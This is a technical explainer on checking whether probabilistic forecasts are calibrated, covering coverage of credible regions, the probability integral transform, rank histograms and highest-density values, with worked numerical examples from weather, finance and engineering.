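# Checking whether stated probability distributions are calibrated: coverage, highest-density values and the probability integral transform

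## Stated distributions, credible regions and coverage

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the values an unknown quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single number. The Bank of England has published inflation forecasts in this form, meteorologists issue them for temperature and wind, and a physicist who estimates a constant by Bayesian methods also ends up with a distribution. Calibration is the agreement between such distributions and the values that turn out to be true. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) say that nobody should be able to tell the real outcomes from random draws from the stated distributions.

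Suppose an engineer says there is a 90% probability that a repair will take between 10 and 20 weeks. Once the repair is finished, we can easily check whether the time it took was in that range, but it is harder to check whether 90% was the right probability, since a 90% probability allows for either outcome.

### From a distribution to a region

Suppose the engineer's full distribution is a bell curve with its peak at 15 weeks and a standard deviation of about 3.04 weeks. Two functions describe it. The density, f(x), is the height of the curve at x, measured in probability per unit of x. At 15 weeks the density is about 0.131 per week, so the engineer gives roughly a 13% probability to a finish between 14.5 and 15.5 weeks. At 20 weeks the density has fallen to 0.034 per week. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1. If time is measured in years instead of weeks, the same curve has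 a peak of almost 7 per year.

The cumulative distribution function, F(x), gives the probability of a value at or below x, which is the area under the density curve to the left of x. For the engineer's curve, F(10) = 0.05, F(15) = 0.5 and F(20) = 0.95, so the probability of a value between 10 and 20 is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

A credible region is any set of values to which the stated distribution gives a chosen probability, called the region's nominal level and written α here. The range from 10 to 20 weeks is a 90% credible region, but so is everything below 18.9 weeks, and so is everything above 11.1 weeks. Even the set that leaves out only 14.6 to 15.4 weeks, where the engineer thinks a finish most likely, has a probability of 90%. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) notes that infinitely many regions exist at any level. Anyone who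 checks regions against outcomes must therefore first fix a rule for choosing one. One common rule takes the central interval, which cuts off equal probability on each side. Another takes the highest-density region, the smallest one that holds the required probability. The two rules give the same region for a symmetric bell curve.

### Coverage and the three verdicts

Once the true values are in, checking is a matter of counting. For n cases with true values y₁, …, yₙ and regions R₁(α), …, Rₙ(α),

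coverage at level α = (number of cases in which yᵢ lies in Rᵢ(α)) ÷ n.

The cases need not share a unit or a subject, because a hit counts the same in each. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) pooled 1,000 forecasting questions, including one about the 2025 silver supply deficit in millions of ounces and one about the size of an international climate-finance pledge.

Stated distributions are conservative if coverage exceeds the nominal level, calibrated if it equals that level, and overconfident if it falls short. Overconfidence usually means that the regions are too narrow, but it can also mean that they are in the wrong place. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 language models for 90% intervals, and the highest coverage was 79.1%, so all 11 were overconfident.

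Some sources treat overconfidence as a worse error than conservatism. The University of British Columbia's teaching notes *Bayesian calibration* rate coverage above the nominal level as "not too bad" and coverage below it as "bad!". In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) discuss methods that infer a scientific simulator's parameters from data. They argue that a region that is too small can exclude a plausible value and send the science in the wrong direction, while a region that is too large merely fails to exclude an implausible one. They compare two approximations to the same true distribution, one too narrow and one too wide. A classifier trained to tell samples of the approximation from samples of the truth scores 0.7 in both cases, where 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart. The two approximations are equally wrong by that measure,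 but only the narrow one would lead a scientist to rule out values that should be kept.

I think the argument is sound for someone whose job is to rule values out, and weaker for a planner who has to pay for every extra week of contingency. It also sets no limit on how wide an interval can be. As Qin and Andriushchenko remark, an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. Coverage doesn't measure how far a distribution narrows down the possibilities. Entropy, a measure of spread, is one way to measure this.

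### The normal example

Calibration can be checked exactly in an artificial example where the true distribution is known. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives one. A number m follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is then drawn from N(m, 1). In weather terms, m stands for the latest observable state of the atmosphere, which is all a forecaster could know in advance. The rest is chance, with a standard deviation of 1.

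Three forecasters in this world all know m. Each states a normal distribution with mean m, but their stated standard deviations s are 0.5, 1 and 2. The central 90% region of such a distribution runs from m − 1.645s to m + 1.645s. The difference between the outcome and m follows N(0, 1) for every m, so the region contains the outcome with probability 2Φ(1.645s) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). For the 50% region, 0.674 replaces 1.645.

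| Stated standard deviation | Width of 90% region | Coverage of 50% region | Coverage of 90% region | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 26% | 59% | overconfident |
| 1 | 3.29 | 50% | 90% | calibrated |
| 2 | 6.58 | 82% | 99.9% | conservative |

Gneiting and colleagues call the forecaster who states 1 ideal, because the stated distribution is exactly the one that generates the outcomes. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster's 90% regions covered 90.0% of the outcomes and the 50% regions covered 51.2%. Even an ideal forecaster's observed coverage rarely equals the nominal level exactly.

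Coverage can match the nominal level at one level by accident. Suppose a forecaster knows m but states a distribution that is flat from m − 1.83 to m + 1.83 and zero outside. The central 90% region is again m ± 1.645, and its coverage is 90%, as good as the ideal forecaster's. But the central 50% region covers 64% of outcomes, and the central 99% region covers only 93%. This forecaster is conservative in the middle and overconfident far out, yet passes at 90%, the level most people would think to check. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, raise the same worry about checks on 90% intervals, which leave every other level untested. A stated distribution is calibrated without qualification only when its coverage matches the nominal level at all levels.

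### Why one outcome is not enough

If the engineer's repair takes 23 weeks, the engineer may have been overconfident, but a calibrated forecaster also misses a 90% region one time in ten. The forecaster in the table who states 0.5 misses 41% of the time, so a single miss is about four times as probable from that forecaster as from the ideal one. A single hit is only about one and a half times as probable from the ideal forecaster as from the one who states 0.5. Either result is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration.

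We can't compare the engineer's distribution directly with the true one either, because we never observe the true distribution, even after the event, as Diebold and colleagues point out. We see only one number from each case. In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for images that scientists reconstruct from noisy measurements. A dataset typically holds one true image per measurement, so nobody can check directly whether the stated distribution was right for that measurement.

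Pooling cases makes it easier to tell the two forecasters apart. Over 20 cases, the ideal forecaster should score about 18 hits with 90% regions and the overconfident one about 12, but the scores vary enough that the two could still occasionally be confused. Over 100 independent cases, the expected scores are 90, give or take 3, and 59, give or take 5, so confusion is very unlikely. If one recession drives most of the outcomes, 100 cases hold much less information than 100 independent ones would. Pooling can also hide errors, since regions that are too wide in some cases can make up for regions that are too narrow in others.

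### Where the true values come from

For the engineer, the natural cases to collect are past repairs for which the engineer gave a range beforehand. These are resolved forecasts, in which someone states a distribution and the answer becomes known later. They are the most convincing evidence but the slowest to gather, and the forecaster must not have seen the answer. Qin and Andriushchenko took their questions from news that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, gave the models background articles from no later than August 2025, and included only models whose documented knowledge ended before September 2025.

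Testing on held-out data is quicker. A researcher fits a model to part of a dataset and uses it to predict distributions for the rest, where the true values are already known. In *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026), a neural network predicts a distribution for each cloud property, and coverage is the share of test points within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. The nominal level is about 0.68, the probability that a normal distribution assigns to that interval. The weakness of this method is that held-out cases usually resemble the cases used for fitting, but future cases may not.

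Simulations can supply as many known true values as computing time allows. The UBC notes describe a loop that draws a true parameter and a dataset from a known joint distribution, computes the 90% credible interval from the dataset alone, and records whether the interval contains the parameter. Hermans and colleagues estimate coverage in the same way for simulators of particle collisions, epidemics and gravitational waves, among others. They assume that the simulator describes the real process correctly, so a good result shows that the method's inferences from the model are correct, but not whether the model itself is accurate.

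### Good guesses and yes-or-no probabilities

Calibration is different from accuracy of the central guess. In the normal example, all three forecasters name the same central value, m, so their guesses are equally accurate in every case, yet their coverage ranges from 59% to 99.9%. A forecaster with poor instruments, whose central guesses miss by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, is still calibrated if the distributions stated around those guesses also have a standard deviation of 3.

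Remy and colleagues warn that training a model on squared error does not reward the right spread and can favour overconfident models. In the normal example, suppose a judge takes one random draw from each forecaster's distribution and scores its squared distance from the outcome, so that lower scores are better. The expected score is 1 + s². The ideal forecaster gets 2, the forecaster who states s = 0.5 gets 1.25, and a forecaster who states no uncertainty would get 1.

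The other related topic is the calibration of yes-or-no probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain, where the forecast is a single number. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* defines the check as collecting the occasions when the stated probability was close to some value, say 70%, and checking whether the event happened on about 70% of them. His 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters do well on this test, and adds that passing it does not by itself make forecasts good.

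The two checks are related, because "the truth lies in my 90% region" is a yes-or-no claim with a stated probability. But a distribution answers infinitely many yes-or-no questions, and some of them don't separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. All three forecasters correctly give a 50% probability that the outcome will exceed m. For m + 1, they give 2%, 16% and 31%, and the correct probability is 16%. Resin and colleagues show that many definitions of calibration are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes but not for quantities on a scale, so it matters to say which check a forecaster has passed.

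### A short history

The probability integral transform, the main tool for checking all levels at once, began as a way of testing whether a sample came from a supposed population. Karl Pearson (1933), in *On a method of determining whether a sample of size n supposed…*, replaced each observation with the probability of a value at or below it under the supposed distribution, then judged the resulting probabilities together. R. A. Fisher had published essentially the same method a year earlier. According to Bera and Ghosh (2002), in *Neyman's Smooth Test and its applications in econometrics*, Pearson learned of this only after the paper was typeset, and let the paper stand. Rosenblatt (1952), in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, extended the transform to several variables at once, and later writers have usually given Rosenblatt the credit for the whole idea. Dawid (1984), in *Present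 Position and Potential Developments*, proposed using the transform to judge forecasters only on the forecasts they issued and the outcomes that followed. Economists had mostly evaluated single-number forecasts until then, and still did for some time. In 1998, Diebold and colleagues used the transform to evaluate whole distributions and tried it on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, when banks had begun to need distributions of what their portfolios might lose.

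## The probability integral transform

The result of a coverage check can depend on the level chosen. The forecaster with the flat distribution passed at 90% but failed at 50% and 99%. The probability integral transform removes the need to choose levels. It turns each case into one number between 0 and 1, the PIT value, and from a collection of PIT values you can calculate the coverage of every central interval.

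For a stated distribution with cumulative distribution function F and a true value y, the PIT value is

u = F(y),

the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the true one. If u is 0.5, the truth fell on the stated median. If u is 0.99, the forecaster gave only a 1% probability to anything higher.

The engineer's forecast for a repair is a normal distribution with a mean of 15 weeks and a standard deviation of 3.04 weeks. The repair takes 17 weeks, which is 0.658 standard deviations above the mean, so u = Φ(0.658) = 0.745. A commuter thinks a bus will come within 20 minutes, with every minute equally likely, so F(y) = y/20. The bus comes after 3 minutes, which gives u = 0.15. A plant manager gives a pump's remaining life an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 years, F(y) = 1 − e^(−y/4). The pump lasts 10 years, which gives u = 1 − e^(−2.5) = 0.918. The three values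 of u have no units, so they can be pooled.

### Why the values should be uniform

Suppose F is continuous and increasing, and the outcome Y is a random draw from F. Pick any p between 0 and 1, and let q be the value at which F(q) = p. Since F is increasing, F(Y) ≤ p happens exactly when Y ≤ q. Therefore

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = p.

A quantity that falls at or below p with probability p, for every p between 0 and 1, is uniformly distributed on that interval. This holds whatever the shape of F, so if a forecaster states the correct distribution in every case, the pooled PIT values should be uniform even when the distributions differ. Uniform PIT values don't prove that the stated distributions are correct, because a forecaster can state the wrong distribution in every case and still get uniform values.

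### Reading the histogram

PIT values are usually shown in a histogram with equal bins. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With ten bins, the bar from 0.1 to 0.2 counts the outcomes that fell in a range to which the forecaster gave a 10% probability. If 15% of outcomes fell there, the forecaster gave that range too little probability.

Diebold and colleagues show that, for a very large sample, the height of the histogram at u is g(y)/f(y), where y is the value with F(y) = u, g is the true density and f is the stated one. The bars are therefore higher than 1 wherever g exceeds f.

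The formula explains the common histogram shapes. In the normal example, outcomes come from N(m, 1). If the forecaster states a standard deviation of 0.5, the true density is half the stated density at m and about 200 times the stated density two units away, so the histogram is U-shaped. If the forecaster states 2, the ratio of true to stated density is 2 at m and 0.07 three units away, so the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the stated width is right but the centre is 0.5 too high, outcomes tend to fall low in the stated distribution. PIT values then cluster near 0 and thin out towards 1, so the histogram slopes downwards.

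The table gives the percentage of outcomes in each bin for these forecasters and for a fourth, whose centre is off by 1 in either direction. A calibrated forecaster would have 10% in every bin.

| PIT value | Too narrow (0.5) | Too wide (2) | Centre 0.5 too high | Centre off by 1, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 26.1 | 0.5 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
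| 0.3–0.4 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 5.0 | 19.4 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 5.0 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 26.1 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 20.0 |

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, plot the same three shapes from 100,000 simulated outcomes. Meteorologists call a forecaster underdispersed if its distributions are too narrow and overdispersed if they are too wide.

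Real data can combine these shapes. When Diebold and colleagues gave every day's S&P 500 return the same normal distribution, they got a histogram they call a butterfly, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. Share returns have fat tails, meaning that very small and very large moves are both more common than under a normal distribution with the same spread, while moderate moves are rarer. The butterfly nearly disappeared once they let the stated spread change from day to day.

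In a small sample, a PIT histogram can look uneven by chance. With 100 independent cases and ten bins, a calibrated forecaster expects 10 cases per bar, give or take 3, so a bar of 6 beside a bar of 14 means little. Large samples allow finer bins, which can reveal spikes that coarse bins largely hide. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) examines a method that learns from past outcomes to turn single-number forecasts into distributions. When the method is applied to three-day wind forecasts from an AI weather model, fine bins clearly show the PIT values clustering near simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

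### A U without narrow forecasts

The last column of the table is U-shaped, even though that forecaster's distributions have exactly the right width. In this case, described by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster knows m and states a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but centres it on m + 1 or m − 1 with equal probability. PIT values pile up near 0 when the centre is too high and near 1 when it is too low, so pooling them gives a U.

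Telling this U from the ordinary kind by eye would take thousands of cases. If a forecaster centres on m and states a standard deviation of 0.66, about 20% of outcomes fall in each outer bin and 6.6% in each of the two middle bins. Here the figures are 20% and 6.1%.

The remedy depends on the cause of the U shape. Someone who takes it to mean that the distributions are too narrow will widen them. Raising the stated standard deviation to 1.41 brings the coverage of the 90% region to about 91%, but makes the region 4.65 wide, whereas correcting the centres would give 90% coverage with a width of 3.29. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns against mistaking errors in the centres for distributions that are too narrow, and calls these errors conditional bias because their direction depends on circumstances.

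Sorting the cases can distinguish a bias that changes with circumstances from a forecast that is too narrow, but only if someone thinks of the right variable to sort by. A temperature forecast that runs too warm in winter and too cool in summer gives a histogram that slopes one way for winter and the other way for summer, whereas a forecast that is too narrow all year gives a U-shaped histogram for both seasons.

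Hamill notes that errors in the observations can also produce a U shape. Suppose a forecaster gives the correct distribution for tomorrow's temperature, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the thermometer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The readings then have a standard deviation of 1.12, and 12.6% of them land in each outer bin, so the forecaster looks slightly overconfident.

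### Coverage from the histogram, and folding

The central interval at level α runs from the point where F equals (1 − α)/2 to the point where F equals (1 + α)/2. The truth lies inside it exactly when u is between (1 − α)/2 and (1 + α)/2, so the interval's coverage is the share of PIT values in that central band of the histogram. With 20 bins, the middle 18 give the coverage of the 90% interval and the middle 10 give the coverage of the 50% interval. In the table above, the middle eight bars give the coverage of the 80% interval, which is 48% for the narrow forecaster, 99% for the wide one, 75% for the one whose centre is too high and 60% for the one who errs in both directions.

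Folding the histogram at its midpoint makes this reading direct. Define

v = |2u − 1|,

which is 0 when the truth falls on the stated median and 1 when it lies at either extreme. The truth is inside the central interval at level α exactly when v ≤ α, so v is the level of the smallest central interval that reaches the truth. The repair has v = 0.49, the bus 0.70 and the pump 0.84. All three truths lie inside their 90% intervals, and only the repair lies inside its 50% interval. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, states the consequence: the share of cases with v ≤ α, drawn as a curve against α, is the coverage curve. Under calibration, v is uniform as well. Overconfident forecasts push the folded values towards 1, and conservative ones push them towards 0.

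Folding discards the side on which the truth fell, so a centre that is 0.5 too high and one that is 0.5 too low give identical folded histograms. A one-sided check for overconfidence on folded values can still detect bias, because bias lowers coverage. The biased forecaster in the table covers 75% at a nominal 80%, and a bias of 1 would lower that to 60%. Valentin's claim that such a check effectively cannot detect bias, and so suits a safety engineer who cares only about the width of the intervals, is therefore too strong.

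Folding completely hides one kind of bias. Suppose the PIT histogram falls in a straight line from a height of 1.5 at u = 0 to 0.5 at u = 1. An equal deficit on the right cancels each surplus on the left, so every central interval has exactly its nominal coverage. The 90% interval misses 10% of the truths, as it should, but 7.4% lie below it and 2.6% above. A planner who worries only about low values should therefore look at the unfolded histogram too.

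The histogram and the coverage figures come from the same PIT values, so each can be used to check the other. Flanagan, Kasha and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts*, forecast the strength of sunlight in Austin and Seattle using two methods, with about 16,000 stated distributions per method from 2022 to 2024. The single-stage method trains a neural network to state the distribution directly. The two-stage method adds a second network that learns the distribution of the first one's errors. They sorted the PIT values into 1,000 bins, so a flat histogram would have about 16 per bin, and applied a chi-square test, which checks whether counts differ from expectation by more than chance. The test rejected the single-stage method (p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less) but not the two-stage method (0.18 to 0.47). They concluded that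 the second stage fixed the calibration.

The paper's coverage figures are inconsistent with its flat histograms. For hour-ahead forecasts in Austin, the two-stage method's 95% intervals covered 92.5% of the true values and its 50% intervals covered 46.1%. The single-stage method's coverage was almost the same, at 92.6% and 46.4%. With 16,000 independent cases, chance moves a coverage of 95% by only about 0.2 percentage points. If 7.5% of true values really lay outside the 95% interval, the 50 outermost bins would hold about 24 cases each instead of 16, and the chi-square test would very probably have rejected the two-stage histogram too. So either the intervals and the histograms come from different calculations or one of them contains an error. Until someone finds out which, the flat histograms are weak evidence that the two-stage method is calibrated.

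### Outcomes with lumps of probability

The proof that PIT values are uniform requires F to be continuous. Rainfall forecasts can violate this condition because they may give a positive probability to exactly zero rain. If that probability is 60% every day, the PIT value is F(0) = 0.6 on every dry day and higher on wet days. Even a perfect forecaster's histogram then has a gap below 0.6 and a spike at 0.6.

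The usual remedy is to randomise. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, give the general formula

u = F(y−) + V × (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the probability of values strictly below y, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the distribution has no lump at y, the bracket is zero and u = F(y) as before. On a dry day, F(0−) = 0 and F(0) = 0.6, so u is a random number between 0 and 0.6. Dry days happen 60% of the time and spread evenly over the first 60% of the scale. Wet days fill the rest, and the whole is uniform again.

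Because of the random numbers, two people with the same forecasts and outcomes get slightly different histograms. This hardly matters when there are many cases, but when there are few, one can avoid random numbers by spreading each dry day's count evenly over the bins below 0.6.

Lumps also break the link between the transform and coverage. The central 50% interval of the rain forecast runs from the 25th percentile, which is zero, to the 75th, a positive amount. It contains all the dry days and the lighter wet ones, so a perfect rain forecast would cover 75% of outcomes and look conservative.

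### Ensembles and rank histograms

Weather services often have no formula for F. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the results, called an ensemble, as a sample from the stated distribution. In place of the PIT value, they use the rank of the true value among the ensemble members, which is 1 plus the number of members below it. With m members, the rank runs from 1 to m + 1.

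If the truth and the m members are independent draws from one distribution, the truth is equally likely to take any place in the ordering. Each rank then has probability 1/(m + 1), and the histogram of ranks should be flat. Three groups of meteorologists independently proposed this rank histogram, also called the Talagrand diagram, in 1996 and 1997. Its shapes mean the same as those of the PIT histogram. Checks on Bayesian software use the same ranking argument.

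The truth falls outside the range of a perfect ensemble of m members with probability 2/(m + 1), which is 20% for 9 members and about 4% for 50. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble with that 4% and finds rates of 3.1% to 5.5% across variables one day ahead and 4.6% to 5.2% ten days ahead, which is close to calibrated.

Other AI ensembles have too little spread. For monthly global climate, *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) reports that the AI models are too narrow and the physics-based ensemble is too wide, with the physics-based ensemble having the larger error. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI weather models on tropical cyclones and also found calibration errors in the rank histograms. The AI models were still better at predicting where a storm would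 be than the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. The best of them, FGN, gave the observed positions a higher density than ECMWF's ensemble did in about 90% of 41 storms.

A rank histogram for one place and one variable doesn't show whether an ensemble captures how places vary together. An ensemble can have the right spread for each of two neighbouring towns but lack the correlation between their temperatures. Both towns' histograms will be flat, but the histogram for the average of the two will be U-shaped, because the ensemble's averages vary too little. Hamill therefore recommends checking combinations of variables as well.

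### Forecasts several steps ahead

The order of the PIT values in time carries information, as does their spread between 0 and 1. If a forecaster uses everything known so far and each time issues a correct distribution for the next period, then each new PIT value is uniform whatever the earlier ones were, so the values are independent as well as uniform. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that uniformity alone does not show whether the values are independent.

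Diebold and colleagues show that a check of uniformity alone can miss dependence between days. They simulated daily returns whose volatility rises and falls, and forecast the same long-run distribution every day. The histogram of PIT values was almost perfectly flat. But the squared distances of the PIT values from their mean were strongly correlated from one day to the next, because extreme returns tend to follow extreme returns and the forecast did not account for this.

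For longer horizons, some dependence between PIT values is unavoidable. Suppose an economist forecasts inflation two months ahead, every month. The January forecast is for March and the February forecast is for April. If an oil shock in March pushes inflation up and it stays up, both forecasts will be too low, because the economist made them before the shock. The March forecast, for May, takes the shock into account. So even if the forecasts are ideal, PIT values one month apart are dependent, while those two months apart are not. In general, ideal forecasts h steps ahead give PIT values that can depend on each other up to h − 1 steps apart.

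A random walk adds an independent normal shock each month, so the error of a forecast h months ahead is the sum of h shocks. Forecasts made one month apart share h − 1 of these shocks, so the correlation between their errors is (h − 1)/h, which is 0.5 at two months and 0.92 at twelve. Each PIT value is still uniform, so the histogram flattens out over many decades. But ten years of monthly forecasts at a twelve-month horizon give 120 PIT values from only about ten separate years, and one bad spell can easily produce a marked slope in the histogram. Flanagan and colleagues' day-ahead sunlight forecasts also overlap, since they are made every half hour, but a chi-square test assumes that their PIT values are independent.

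Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the series of PIT values and testing each part separately. With forecasts two steps ahead, the odd-numbered values should be independent and uniform, and so should the even-numbered ones. This suits financial data with thousands of days. Splitting 120 monthly inflation forecasts made twelve months ahead leaves twelve series of ten values each, too few to detect much.

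Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use a weaker requirement, that each PIT value should be uniform given those at least h steps older. They accumulate evidence against calibration month by month, using a method that stays valid however often the results are checked. They tested forecasts of US, euro-area and Swiss inflation at horizons of 1 to 12 months. Simple models, such as one that predicts no change, were generally well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series jointly, tended to be overconfident. Their failures clustered around the global financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic rise in prices in the euro area. Tests on the whole sample often missed such episodes.

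## Highest-density regions and HPD values

A PIT value measures how much probability lies below the truth, and "below" has a clear meaning for a single number such as a repair time or an inflation rate. Many forecasts, though, concern several quantities at once. Izbicki and Lee (2017), in *Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation*, use the words of a tweet to estimate where its author was, so each stated distribution spreads probability over a map, where no place is below another. A tweet about Long Beach gets some probability around Long Beach, California, and some around Long Beach, Connecticut.

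### Why the PIT stops at one dimension

The nearest substitute is the probability that every quantity falls at or below its true value. On the map, that is the probability of a place to the south and west of the true one. The choice of corner is arbitrary, since the probability of a place to the north and east is just as good a summary and gives a different number. Harrison, Sutton and colleagues (2015) note in *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* that n quantities give 2ⁿ − 1 independent probabilities of this kind around each point, or 1,023 for ten quantities.

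Fixing a corner doesn't help, because the values need not be uniform even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose a forecast correctly states that two quantities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that both are at or below their observed values x and y is then xy, and this product falls at or below p with probability p − p ln p. So 33% of the values land below 0.1, where a PIT histogram should have 10%. If the two quantities were always equal, the values would be uniform. The shape of the histogram therefore depends on how the quantities are related as well as on calibration. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022) starts from this problem and reviews the alternatives people have used.

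Rosenblatt's extension of the transform computes the PIT value of the first quantity as usual, then the PIT value of the second under its stated distribution given the true value of the first, and so on. For a correct forecast these values are independent and uniform. Knüppel and colleagues point out that the quantities have no natural order. When the forecast is wrong, taking temperature before wind gives different values from taking wind before temperature, so a forecast can pass in one order and fail in the other. They also point out that the method more or less requires a formula for the stated distribution.

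### Ranking values by density

Highest-density regions avoid the question of what lies below what, because they rank values by how dense the forecaster made them. For a stated density f, the highest-density region at level α is

R(α) = {y : f(y) ≥ c},

with the threshold c set so that the region has probability α. One can picture f as a landscape over the map and c as a water level. The region is whatever land stays dry, and lowering the water adds land until the dry part holds 90% of the probability.

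No region with the same probability is smaller than the highest-density region. Harrison and colleagues prove this by replacing a small piece of the region with a piece from outside that has the same probability. The density outside is never higher than the density inside, so the new piece must be at least as large as the old one.

The highest-density region and the central interval are the same for the engineer's bell curve, but they differ for the plant manager's exponential forecast for the pump. The central 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 12.0 years, so it leaves out the first ten weeks, where the stated density is highest. The 90% highest-density region runs from 0 to 9.2 years.

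The HPD value of a true value y is the probability that the forecast gave to denser points:

h(y) = P(f(Y′) > f(y)),

where Y′ is a random draw from the stated distribution. HPD stands for highest posterior density or highest predictive density, depending on the field. The tail value is t = 1 − h. A tail value of 0.03 means that only 3% of the stated probability lies at points as thin as the truth or thinner. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, use the tail value to flag odd data points and call it the surprisal probability, after the surprisal −log f(y). Weather forecasters know a version of the same quantity as the Box density ordinate transform, after a 1980 paper by George Box.

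For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tail value is 2[1 − Φ(|y − μ|/σ)], the ordinary two-sided p-value. The 17-week repair has a tail value of 0.51. The pump that lasted 10 years has an HPD value of 0.918, equal to its PIT value, because under an exponential forecast the points with higher density are exactly the smaller ones. If the pump had failed after a week, its PIT value would be 0.005 and its folded value 0.99, so it would fall outside the central 95% interval. Its HPD value would also be 0.005, so, judged by density, a failure in the first week would be among the least surprising outcomes.

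Suppose a forecast for the temperatures in two neighbouring towns is a two-dimensional normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. If the towns turn out a and b standard deviations warmer than their forecast means, the tail value is exp(−d²/2), where d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²)/0.36. If both towns are 1.5 standard deviations warmer than forecast, d² is 2.5 and the tail value is 0.29. If one is 1.5 standard deviations warmer and the other 1.5 colder, d² is 22.5 and the tail value is about 0.00001, even though each town's forecast, judged separately, looks equally good in both cases.

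### Why HPD values are uniform

The true value lies in R(α) exactly when its HPD value is at most α. If the true value is a random draw from the stated distribution, it lands in R(α) with probability α, because that is how we chose the threshold. Therefore

P(h(Y) ≤ α) = P(Y in R(α)) = α

for every α, which makes h uniform between 0 and 1. The number of dimensions never enters the argument. Harrison and colleagues put it in terms of thin shells: growing the region by a shell of volume dV at density f raises its probability by f dV, and f dV is also the chance that the truth falls in that shell.

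The density at the true value is a single number whatever the dimension of y, and the tail value is the PIT value of that number. The proof for the PIT therefore shows that the tail value is uniform, provided no single density height has positive probability. A flat stretch in the density can break this condition, because every point on it has the same height.

Like PIT values, HPD values can be pooled across forecasts of any shape, and they can also be pooled when the forecasts cover different numbers of quantities. As with folded PIT values, too many HPD values near 1 suggest overconfident forecasts, and too many near 0 suggest conservative ones.

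Harrison and colleagues tried the method on 800 points in two dimensions. The reference distribution was a correlated normal, and they drew the points from its mirror image, which has the same spread along each axis but the opposite correlation. Separate checks on each axis did not reject the reference distribution (p-values of 0.41 and 0.51), but the joint check did, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶.

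The joint check isn't always more sensitive. In a test that instead rotated the distribution of the points by 15 degrees, the joint check gave a p-value of 0.59, while the single-axis checks gave 0.00003 and 0.002. The rotation made the points too spread out along one axis and too bunched along the other, and these errors largely cancelled in the joint HPD values. Running both kinds of check takes little extra effort.

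### The recipe from draws

Few densities allow an exact calculation of h, but it is easy to estimate if one can draw from the stated distribution and evaluate its density:

1. Draw many values from the stated distribution.
2. Compute the density at each draw and at the true value.
3. Take the share of draws with a higher density than the true value. This is the HPD value.

Harrison and colleagues recommend this recipe for Bayesian analyses, whose software usually returns a set of draws and the density at each. The recipe uses only the order of the densities, so they need only be correct up to a constant factor. This helps because the constant is often the hardest part of a Bayesian calculation.

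With 1,000 independent draws, an HPD value of 0.90 can be estimated to within about 0.01. Estimates far out in the tails have larger relative errors. If the true tail value is 0.003, only about three of the 1,000 draws will have lower density than the truth, and about one time in twenty none will. An estimated tail value of exactly 0 therefore doesn't mean that the forecaster ruled the truth out.

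### A forecast with two peaks

An analyst expects a court ruling to move a company's share price by about 3% and thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely. The stated distribution for the percentage change is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1). After the ruling, the price doesn't change.

The PIT value is 0.5 because the true value is the stated median, so it lies inside every central interval. Yet the analyst thought this outcome very unlikely, with a density of 0.0044 at 0 against 0.20 at each peak. The density is lower only at points more than 5.76 from zero, which have a total probability of 0.003. The tail value is therefore 0.003 and the HPD value is 0.997.

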